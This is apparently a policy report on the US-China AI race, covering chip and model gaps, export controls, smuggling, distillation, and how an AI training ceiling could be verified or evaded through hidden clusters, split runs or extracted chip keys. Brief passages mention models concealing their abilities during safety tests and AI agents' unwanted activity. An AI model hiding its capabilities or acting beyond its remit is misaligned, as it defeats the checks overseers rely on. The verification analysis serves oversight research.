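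The declaration was also a weak provocation, since it binds nobody, does not name China and takes nothing away from any Chinese company. The Shenzhen summit still took place, but nobody knows what the two governments would have agreed there without the declaration. China may have arrived willing to put the understanding on military AI in writing and then decided against it, or it may never have considered doing so.

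China broke off talks on climate in 2022 and on nuclear weapons in 2024, both times over Taiwan. It cares far more about Taiwan than about a working group on supply chains. But Taiwan is also a partner in Pax Silica, and admitting it as a full member could provoke Beijing in a way that the November signing did not.

The MATCH Act would be a harder test of whether the US can negotiate with China while building a coalition of allies. If the Netherlands and Japan stopped servicing machines in Chinese chip plants, those plants would be affected within months. If Beijing still answered the incident channel and sent its specialists to talks after that, the claim that the US can do both would have much better support than it has now.

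## How large the US and allied lead is, and what leverage it gives

By most estimates from 2026, the best Chinese AI models are three to nine months behind the best American ones. China is three to four years behind in chips, and it makes only a few percent as much AI computing power as American companies and their allied suppliers. People who think US policy is working tend to cite the chip gap rather than the smaller model gap, which is the one critics who think it has failed tend to cite.

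### Months behind in models

In May 2026 McGuire put the gap at eight months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had reported the same gap on 1 May after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

CAISI estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from which questions the models answer correctly. Each additional 200 points on its scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 about 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

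On DeepSeek's own tests, the model was only about two months behind. The estimates differ because the tests used different questions. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on public mathematics competitions, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a software test that CAISI keeps private, and 32% to 71% on a set of hacking challenges. Developers can tune a model for public tests, so private ones are a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar work. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. But it compared only publicly released models, which left out Mythos, so the gap between the best existing systems was probably wider.

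Other estimates are close to CAISI's. Mallaby told The Wire China in May that China was six months behind. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months in November. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (Parekh 2026) summarises a report in The Information that DeepSeek's researchers put the lead at about three to six months in internal discussions in October. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a Stanford University study that found China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead", but the study also considered research and citations.

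The faster models improve, the more each month of lead matters. If their capability doubles every four months, as McGuire claims, a three-month lead makes the leader's models 1.7 times as capable as its rival's. An eight-month lead makes them 4 times as capable, and a 24-month lead makes them 64 times as capable.

### Years behind in chips

Researchers usually compare computing power in "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this figure is a chip's peak calculation speed divided by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The measure ignores memory and software, and it probably overstates the usable power of Chinese chips because Nvidia's software makes better use of the hardware.

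The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Huawei's chips are much weaker. Their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, just under 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents Nvidia would produce. Huawei's newest chip is about half as fast as the H100. The gap is smaller per dollar. If Huawei's chip sells for about $20,000, Nvidia's comparable product provides roughly 3.4 times as much calculation speed per dollar.

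The lead in chips belongs to the allies as much as to the United States, because Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. Epoch AI's researchers think Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign memory this year. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

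McGuire's often-quoted 2% is also a production figure. He expects China to make about 2% as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire's 2026 figure is probably lower because his US total also includes AI chips designed by Google and Amazon.

Estimates of Chinese chip production have been badly wrong before. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview, McGuire defended a US government estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now puts the number at 800,000, many of them with foreign parts. But *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, so even another fourfold error would leave a large gap.

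*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The paper estimates the site's power capacity from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and uses estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips are inside. *Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Only two other Chinese sites seem likely to match or slightly exceed it.

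China's share of the computing power already in use is larger than its share of new production, because Chinese companies also own foreign chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one, while Wang puts it at about seven to one. Anthropic cites a study that expects eleven to one if the US tightens its controls.

| What the estimate compares | China as a share of the US | Source |
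|---|---|---|
| AI computing power made in 2026, China and all US firms | About 2% | McGuire |
| AI computing power made in 2026, Huawei and Nvidia | Just under 4% | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2 | About 7% | Cottier and Bye |
| Total AI computing power, if the US tightens controls | About 9% | Anthropic |
| Total AI computing power in late 2026 | About 11% to 14% | Parrack and Freedom Frequency |

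The large US advantage in computing power produces a lead of only months, partly because American companies divide that computing power among themselves and use much of it to serve customers. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. Since researchers can't run every experiment at once, this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast. Chinese companies also make up some of the difference by using American technology.

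### How Chinese companies stay close

Washington has repeatedly changed its rules on Nvidia's sales to China. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with earlier limits. The US government banned exports of the chip to China in April 2025, reversed the ban that summer, and in December agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

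Sales did not reach that scale. Parekh, citing the New York Times, writes that Beijing has been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. On 17 November 2026, a day after the Commerce Department announced its latest restrictions, Nvidia said it was halting all sales to China. Legal sales have therefore narrowed the lead less than critics of the H200 decision feared.

Smuggling has continued. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to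 any customer it thought would divert them to China, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

Huang's admission does not show how many chips reached China, but one criminal case gives a sense of the scale. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That sum would buy roughly 60,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips at about $40,000 each, or 150,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the capacity of Horinger. The true number is probably lower, because servers contain other expensive parts and these servers may have held older chips.

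Renting chips abroad may matter more than smuggling them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that foreign data centres would give China about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than Huawei's output for the year. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million. Such renting was largely legal at the time. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, complained that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

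The rule of November 2026 is meant to stop this by requiring data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil to get a US licence before hosting advanced chips for Chinese users. Existing centres have until about mid-February 2027 to get one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, which relied on foreign data centres to train its Kimi K3 model, has already dropped a $150 million deal in Indonesia. But Chinese companies may still rent through intermediaries, and Washington will need help to find them. Of the five countries, only Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration.

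Distillation lets a company skip some of the research a new model would otherwise need. Anthropic says Chinese labs have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have policed this much more aggressively. Chinese researchers say the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible.

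Open-weight releases help Chinese developers build on one another's work. Such releases may become rarer, since Anthropic says Chinese laboratories now keep their best models private. However, DeepSeek V4, the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested by May, was open-weight.

### Whether the controls have failed

Mallaby supported the chip controls in January 2023 because he expected them to give the United States a big lead. He now thinks they have failed, because they have slowed China a little but not stopped it from building powerful AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better enforcement would not be enough, because AI progress no longer depends so heavily on hardware.

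Critics also think the controls have strengthened Chinese industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are starting to run popular models and even train some, and that Chinese developers are publishing models that need less computing power. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts the cost of disruption to chip companies, many of them American or allied, at hundreds of billions of dollars.

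Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei's history shows they work. McGuire says that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, and TSMC manufactured it. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024. Anthropic adds that Beijing began spending heavily on chips years before the controls, so the controls did not create its ambition to be self-sufficient. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge".

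The controls have held back Chinese chipmaking, but they have not produced a large lead in models, because Chinese companies could use foreign chips and the outputs of American models. McGuire and Mallaby disagree mainly about the future. McGuire told Mallaby that the chip shortage would hurt more as models needed more computing power. The new rules will test this prediction during 2027. If Chinese companies stay within six months of the frontier after losing most of their rented chips, the claim that controls can produce a lead of 18 to 24 months will be hard to defend. The DeepSeek researchers' figure of nine months is well short of that, but it accounts only for the loss of distillation and predates Washington's restrictions on rented computing.

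### Whether a wider lead would make Beijing bargain

McGuire's maximum-pressure strategy works only if falling behind makes Chinese leaders want limits on American AI. The Mythos announcement alarmed some people in China. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, whom Anthropic quotes, compared the country to someone sharpening swords while the other side set up an automatic Gatling gun. Five months after the announcement, Beijing agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, though neither required it to give anything up.

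Beijing has so far responded to pressure on chips mostly by trying to catch up. It discouraged purchases of the H200 even though the chip was better than anything Huawei made, which suggests it would accept slower progress now to depend less on the United States later. Huawei also presented an accelerated plan for new chips in September 2026. A government can build its own industry and negotiate at the same time, but nothing in this record shows that a growing gap has made China more willing to limit its AI.

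Chinese leaders may also care less about the frontier than McGuire assumes. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Beijing's goal is to use AI widely, not to reach artificial general intelligence. If so, cheap models that are eight months old may be good enough for most of its purposes. A lead would then worry Beijing mainly in areas where having the best model matters most, such as hacking and war.

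Brundage and Werner warn that fear could also make China more dangerous. The Cairo Review adds that a government might attack a rival's data centres if it thinks the rival is close to a decisive advantage. The risk is speculative, but it is a particular problem for McGuire's plan, which relies on China seeing American AI as a profound threat.

Mallaby would instead consider loosening the controls in return for a safety agreement. He would not give them up unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin while they stayed in place. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. An offer of that size could be valuable to China, but it could also shrink the lead substantially, and the United States could not take the chips back if China broke the agreement. Licensing rented access to chips in allied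 data centres would be safer, because Washington could withdraw it. But Beijing has turned down chips it was allowed to buy, and might want rented ones even less.

The production figures suggest that the United States has time to negotiate. Brundage and Werner wanted to bargain soon, before Beijing fully mobilised its industry, but Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia this decade. American leverage from chips should therefore last several years if the controls hold. It could disappear much sooner if a future president let China buy better chips.

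A lead could also give the United States some of the benefits of a slowdown without China's agreement. Parrack argues that the United States could slow its own AI research to make it safer and still stay ahead. For example, it could use twice as much computing power for research as China does and devote the rest to safety, security and serving customers. Parrack warns, however, that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or distil American models.

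### Whether a coalition could contain the risks alone

A coalition that controls most of the world's computing power could greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems. The largest systems are mostly American, and so are the companies behind the most serious known accidents. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unwanted activity by its agents. Stricter rules for American laboratories would reduce the risk even if China did nothing, at least while Chinese systems remained less capable.

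More computing power also helps with defence. Parrack calculates that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, enough to put several defenders against every AI attacker. They would help to find and fix software flaws, but would help much less against a biological weapon, because they could not stop a virus that was already spreading.

China's small share of computing power does little to stop terrorists or criminals from misusing its models. Training a frontier model takes far more chips than running one that someone has downloaded. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented Nvidia chips. The model was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

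A longer lead would only delay this problem. If China were eight months behind, a Chinese company might match Mythos around December 2026. If it were 24 months behind, that would not happen until April 2028, which would give banks and hospitals 16 more months to repair their software.

Beijing might restrict dangerous open-weight models for its own reasons. The head of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby that the firm was unsure how much longer it could publish its models' weights. Mallaby expects the Chinese government to see a model like Mythos as a threat to its own networks. But he points out that Beijing could ban such a model at home and still let companies publish it abroad, where it would mainly disrupt Western systems. The allies could not prevent that by controlling chips, so they would need either an agreement with Beijing or much better defences.

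## What could be verified under each route

An agreement with Beijing would be worth little if neither government could tell whether the other was keeping it. Researchers have studied verification most closely for limits on training. The United States and China could agree, for example, that nobody would use more than 10^26 operations, or steps of arithmetic, to train a single model.

### The size of a forbidden training run

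In training, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4×10^14 operations per second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum. One chip would need about 2.9 million days to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster of 30,000 chips would need 96 days and draw about 30 megawatts throughout.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Their cooling equipment makes them recognisable. The 10,000 chips could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but they would need cooling towers or large water chillers, and few American buildings of that size have a cooling tower. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre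 above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

Searching for smaller sites also takes longer because there are more of them. Researchers estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single study of public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

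An annual inspection of the biggest sites would also be far too slow. Huawei's Horinger site, with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, could finish the forbidden run in 36 days, and Colossus 2 in Tennessee could in principle finish it in less than three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

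A fixed ceiling also limits capability less as algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. The table applies that rate to the 10^26 run, with the same chips and 96 days.

| Years after the agreement | Operations for the same capability | H100s | Power |
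|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 30,000 | 30 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | 3,300 | 3 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 1,100 | 1 megawatt |

After a year, a developer could stay well below the ceiling and still build the kind of model it was meant to prevent. Lowering the ceiling every year would close this gap, but the ceiling would soon apply to sites too small for satellites to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set an outright limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A run at the lowest limit would need about 300 chips for 96 days, and one at the highest would need about 300,000 chips for the same time, so whether anyone can enforce a limit depends largely on how high it is.

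A state could also get around a ceiling on training by splitting a run among several smaller sites. Nor would the ceiling limit the computing power used to answer questions, and some models become more capable when they use more of it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that any fixed amount of computation can serve as a limit indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

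### How inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, divide the task into parts. For the 10^26 ceiling, an inspector would have to confirm that:

- each declared training run happened as the developer described it
- the run stayed under the ceiling
- declared data centres did not carry out other large runs
- nobody had a large undeclared data centre.

A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so even excellent monitoring of declared sites would achieve little if secret sites were easy to build.

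The table lists the main methods. Most of the readiness estimates come from Scher and Thiergart in late 2024 and assume that the opponent is a capable state. Two years later, many of the technical details remain unsettled, so the waiting times may not have shrunk by two years.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | New chips that never reach a declared site | Under a year for a registry, longer for chips already sold | Who owns how many chips, and where |
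| Location checks | Chips that are not where their owner says | Two to four years | Each chip's approximate location |
| On-chip reporting | Undeclared or misdescribed work | Two to five years | Ideally only whether the chip complied |
| Data-centre inspection | Missing, extra or altered chips | Under a year, given access | The site's size, layout and equipment |
| Checks on declared workloads | False accounts of a training run | One to five years | Code, data and weights, unless a trusted facility protects them |
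| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Under a year | Whatever staff disclose |
| National technical means | Large sites, and sometimes secret projects | Already in use | Often much more than whether a state is complying |

To keep supply records, governments would register each AI chip at the factory and log every transfer until the chip is destroyed. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips, so new chips are fairly easy to track. Chips already in use are harder to track, though Koopmanschap and Barten report that public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that governments could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The forbidden run needs only 30,000 chips.

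Location checks measure how long a chip takes to reply to a signal from servers in known places. A quick reply shows that the chip must be nearby. The chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another computer reply in its place. A state with the chips in its own buildings is much more likely to extract the key than a smuggler is.

The American debate about tracking chips focuses on smugglers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some way of tracking advanced chips, such as inspections, statements from companies or timed signals. The US chip industry's association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill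 Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Even if Foster is right, a system that catches smugglers might not withstand the Chinese government's attempts to defeat it.

On-chip reporting would give the fullest view of what a chip does. The chip would keep a signed record of the programs it ran, and a stricter version would refuse to run unapproved work. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current or next-generation chips are strong enough. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such features in its own and AMD's chips in 2024. If the flaws were in the hardware, owners might have to replace the chips, and replacing 4 million H100s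 at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The United States and China would also have to trust chips designed by each other's companies, including Huawei.

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems because specialists from both countries could examine them before installation. The devices could measure a data centre's power use or record some of the traffic between its chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop a secure processor in a tamper-proof box and fit it beside existing chips in one to three years.

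They also favour a simpler measure that uses existing equipment. Engineers would divide a data centre's chips into groups of about 128 and tightly limit the flow of data between groups. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras, without seeing any code. However, the limits could interfere with permitted work on images and video, and better ways of training models across distant sites might eventually make them ineffective.

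Physical inspection needs the least new technology. Inspectors would count the chips and check their serial numbers. They would also watch the gates, much as American inspectors did at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. This would show that the chips were present but not what they were being used for.

To check a declared training run, inspectors would need the developer's code and data, along with copies of the model saved at intervals during training. They would rerun short segments chosen at random and check whether the results matched. This takes far less computing power than the original run. But it would expose the developer's most valuable secrets, so the work would have to take place in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak. Building one could take years, because each side would suspect the other's hardware.

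Inspectors would then compare the work they had verified with the most that the site's chips could have done. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a 10^26 run would use about 8% of them. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of the chips' time, or more than 99% at a site with a million H100s. Even honest operators might struggle to be so precise, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that a developer reports as 10^25 operations might really involve 1.5×10^25. Although the largest data centres are the easiest to find, their work is the hardest to account for, so the limits on data flow are more attractive there.

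Whistleblowers could reveal almost any kind of violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, and these lists probably left out the people who built and maintained the data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But a government could staff a secret project with a few loyal people and watch them closely, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

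National technical means include satellites and intercepted communications. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, also includes cyber operations in its definition. US-Soviet and US-Russian arms treaties since 1972 have authorised monitoring by national technical means and forbidden the parties to interfere with it. But intelligence can be hard to use as proof, because a government may not want to reveal how it knows something and other countries may be unable to check.

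Several imperfect methods can work well together. If three methods each had a 40% chance of catching a violation and worked independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 78%. That is just above the 75% that deterred cheating in the earlier example with a gain of 90 and a loss of 30. Real methods would not be fully independent, because the same secrecy that kept staff from talking would also hinder spies. But Baker and colleagues note that defeating a technical check usually takes extra people, any of whom might talk.

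### What each route can check

Allies can begin much of this work without China, but they cannot complete it.

| Method | What allies can do without Beijing's consent | What a US-China agreement could add |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Trace the chips, memory and machines that their own companies make | Records from Huawei and Chinese chip plants |
| Location checks | Require them on the chips they export | Checks on Chinese-made chips, and assurance for Beijing about American ones |
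| On-chip reporting | Build it into their own chips and test it | Designs that specialists from both countries have examined |
| Data-centre inspection | Visit sites in member countries | Inspections in China, and Chinese or neutral inspectors at American sites |
| Checks on declared workloads | Re-run work from their own laboratories | Declarations by Chinese developers and a facility that both sides trust |
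| Whistleblowers and interviews | Offer rewards and asylum | Protected reporting and interviews inside both countries |
| National technical means | Pool satellite images and other intelligence | A promise not to interfere |

The allied route is most useful for verifying how chips outside China are used. A country where Chinese companies rent computing power can demand records and inspect the data centre. A Chinese company that trained a model in Singapore would be subject to checks there even if Beijing objected. That gives Washington a reason to seek cooperation on monitoring from other host countries, such as Malaysia and Thailand.

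Chinese-made chips are the largest gap in allied supply records. Huawei's expected output for 2026 equals about 880,000 H100s, enough for 29 clusters of 30,000. Allied governments could estimate this output from the memory and chipmaking machines that their companies have sold to China, but a 5% error would equal 44,000 H100s, more than enough for the forbidden training run.

Pooled intelligence could narrow this gap but not close it. Allied agencies could presumably learn more about Horinger than Epoch AI's researchers did from public information. But even at the lowest estimate of its capacity, the site could complete the forbidden run in 80 days. Satellite images of a site like this show that China could break the rule, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

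Export controls have mixed effects on verification. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in keeping chips in a few countries, since fewer governments would have to take part in an agreement. But the controls push China to make its own chips, which allied companies cannot trace. The controls can also make monitoring technology look hostile. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in its H20 chip, citing American proposals to track exported chips. If Washington uses location checks to enforce a chip ban, it will have more trouble presenting them later as a neutral way to verify an agreement.

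Only a bilateral bargain could reassure Beijing about American laboratories. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, so under an equal ceiling most of the monitoring would fall on American companies. In one of Scher and Thiergart's scenarios, the agreement is largely one-way, and China verifies that American development is moving slowly. Allied inspectors could not easily do this job, because Beijing would have little reason to trust British or Japanese reports about an American company. A neutral agency might be more acceptable, but it would take longer to set up and would have no satellites or spies of its own. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

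Allies could help most by testing verification methods on one another, since a leak between allied laboratories would usually do less harm than a leak to China. Daley cites a precedent from nuclear testing, in which a Group of Scientific Experts from both sides of the Cold War spent two decades developing and testing ideas that governments later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is advancing too quickly for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests, which could start as separate national or unofficial exercises. Chinese specialists would need to join before the designs were final, because Beijing is unlikely to trust equipment that its rivals developed alone.

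### Whether an agreement is "impossible to verify"

McGuire wrote in May 2026 that even if China signed an agreement on AI safety, it would be "impossible to verify". He argues mainly from China's motives and its record on arms control, and does not examine particular verification methods.

Scher and Thiergart reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think governments could probably verify many AI agreements, even if they had to do so very soon, given strong political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries. They accept that most of the technical methods need years of research, but argue that inspectors with enough access can often substitute for them. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and think that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that a determined state could probably evade the chip-based methods until research advances.

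The disagreement is mostly about politics. Scher and Thiergart assume the world would be as determined to act as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. McGuire describes a Chinese government that doesn't want limits at all. Judging by the talks so far, his description is closer to present conditions. Neither government has offered to admit inspectors, and without them nobody could verify a 10^26 ceiling today. But calling verification impossible overstates the technical obstacles, because inspectors could start counting chips within a year of getting access.

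The more hopeful studies also have weaknesses. Scher and Thiergart work for MIRI, which wants an international halt and so has reason to hope that governments could verify one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and commercial obstacles and do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

How much checking is enough is also a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a scientific calculation. Someone who demands certainty that no hidden cluster exists can call any AI agreement unverifiable, but a government that mainly wants early warning of a large violation could accept much less. McGuire expects China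 to fear detection once American AI is far enough ahead, so he seems to object to an agreement now rather than to verification in principle.

### Easier and harder rules

Some promises need much less checking than a ceiling on training. The easiest to check is a promise to shut down a particular data centre, because outsiders can measure its power use and perhaps its heat. It is also easier to prove that something happened than that nothing did. If a developer promised to run an agreed safety test on a declared model, inspectors could watch the test without searching the country for hidden chips. They would still have to confirm that the developer had tested the model it was using, and that the model had not concealed some of its abilities.

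Daley examines a rule that would let developers train models of any size if they declared large runs in advance and accepted monitoring. Finding an undeclared run would be as hard as under a ceiling. But a government could train the same model legally, so it would gain less by cheating, and a lower chance of detection might be enough to deter it. Daley thinks such a rule is plausible only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent.

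Limits on how people use a model are harder to check, because inspectors would have to know about every copy. The best approach Scher and Thiergart found is to keep a model's weights in a few heavily guarded data centres and monitor those. This cannot work for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, the kind of Chinese model that most worries Washington.

A limit on AI research would be even harder to verify. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Inspectors would have to rely more on interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and searching suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows such searches, but no member has ever requested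 one. But Scher sees two advantages for inspectors. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its results.

The promises Washington and Beijing have made so far, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and major military operations, are among the hardest to verify. Compliance depends on software and procedures inside each country's armed forces. Inspectors could count every chip in a command centre without learning whether an officer had weighed a decision or simply approved what a machine recommended.

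## Draft agreements and the political support they would need

Before anyone can inspect a data centre, governments have to agree on a rule, who may send inspectors, and what follows a violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by MIRI in November 2025, provides a full treaty text for a halt led by the United States and China. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes institutions that would begin among American allies, including a Secure Chips Agreement, which would make access to the best chips depend on safety, and a partnership to build frontier AI jointly. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) combines safety rules, chip controls and aid in one club. Of the three, only MIRI's plan has drafted clauses, which makes it easier to criticise in detail.

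| | MIRI's halt | Secure Chips Agreement | Allied partnership | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First members | The United States and China | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | The United States, allied democracies and their companies | The United States and its democratic allies |
| Main rule | No training runs above 10^24 operations | No large exports of the best chips to countries that fail safety checks | Members share the cost of building frontier AI | Members regulate AI at home, share its benefits and keep chips from outsiders |
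| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | An international agency sets standards, and members control exports | Washington, after consulting the others | Members negotiate standards and apply them at home |
| Enforcement | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Loss of chip supplies | Control of access to the best chips | Expulsion, with loss of chips and models |
| How others join | They accept the rules, and the two leaders may give them a seat | They pass the agency's checks | Allies only | Open to most countries that accept all the commitments |

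### The terms of a US-China halt

MIRI's draft would let anyone train a model with up to 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Larger runs would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Further training of existing models would have a stricter limit of 10^23, because many of them already exceed the 10^24 limit and their weights are public.

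These limits would stop frontier development. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the computation the draft allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. Owners would also have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster would therefore be of little use unless training became more efficient, which is why the draft also bans research into better algorithms and chips.

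An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs it from day to day. In an emergency the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The vetoes would make it hard to act against either founder. A challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspicious site, needs the Council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block searches on their own territory. The Council apparently also couldn't find a founder in violation without that founder's vote. Each country would have to rely on its own intelligence and on the threat of acting alone.

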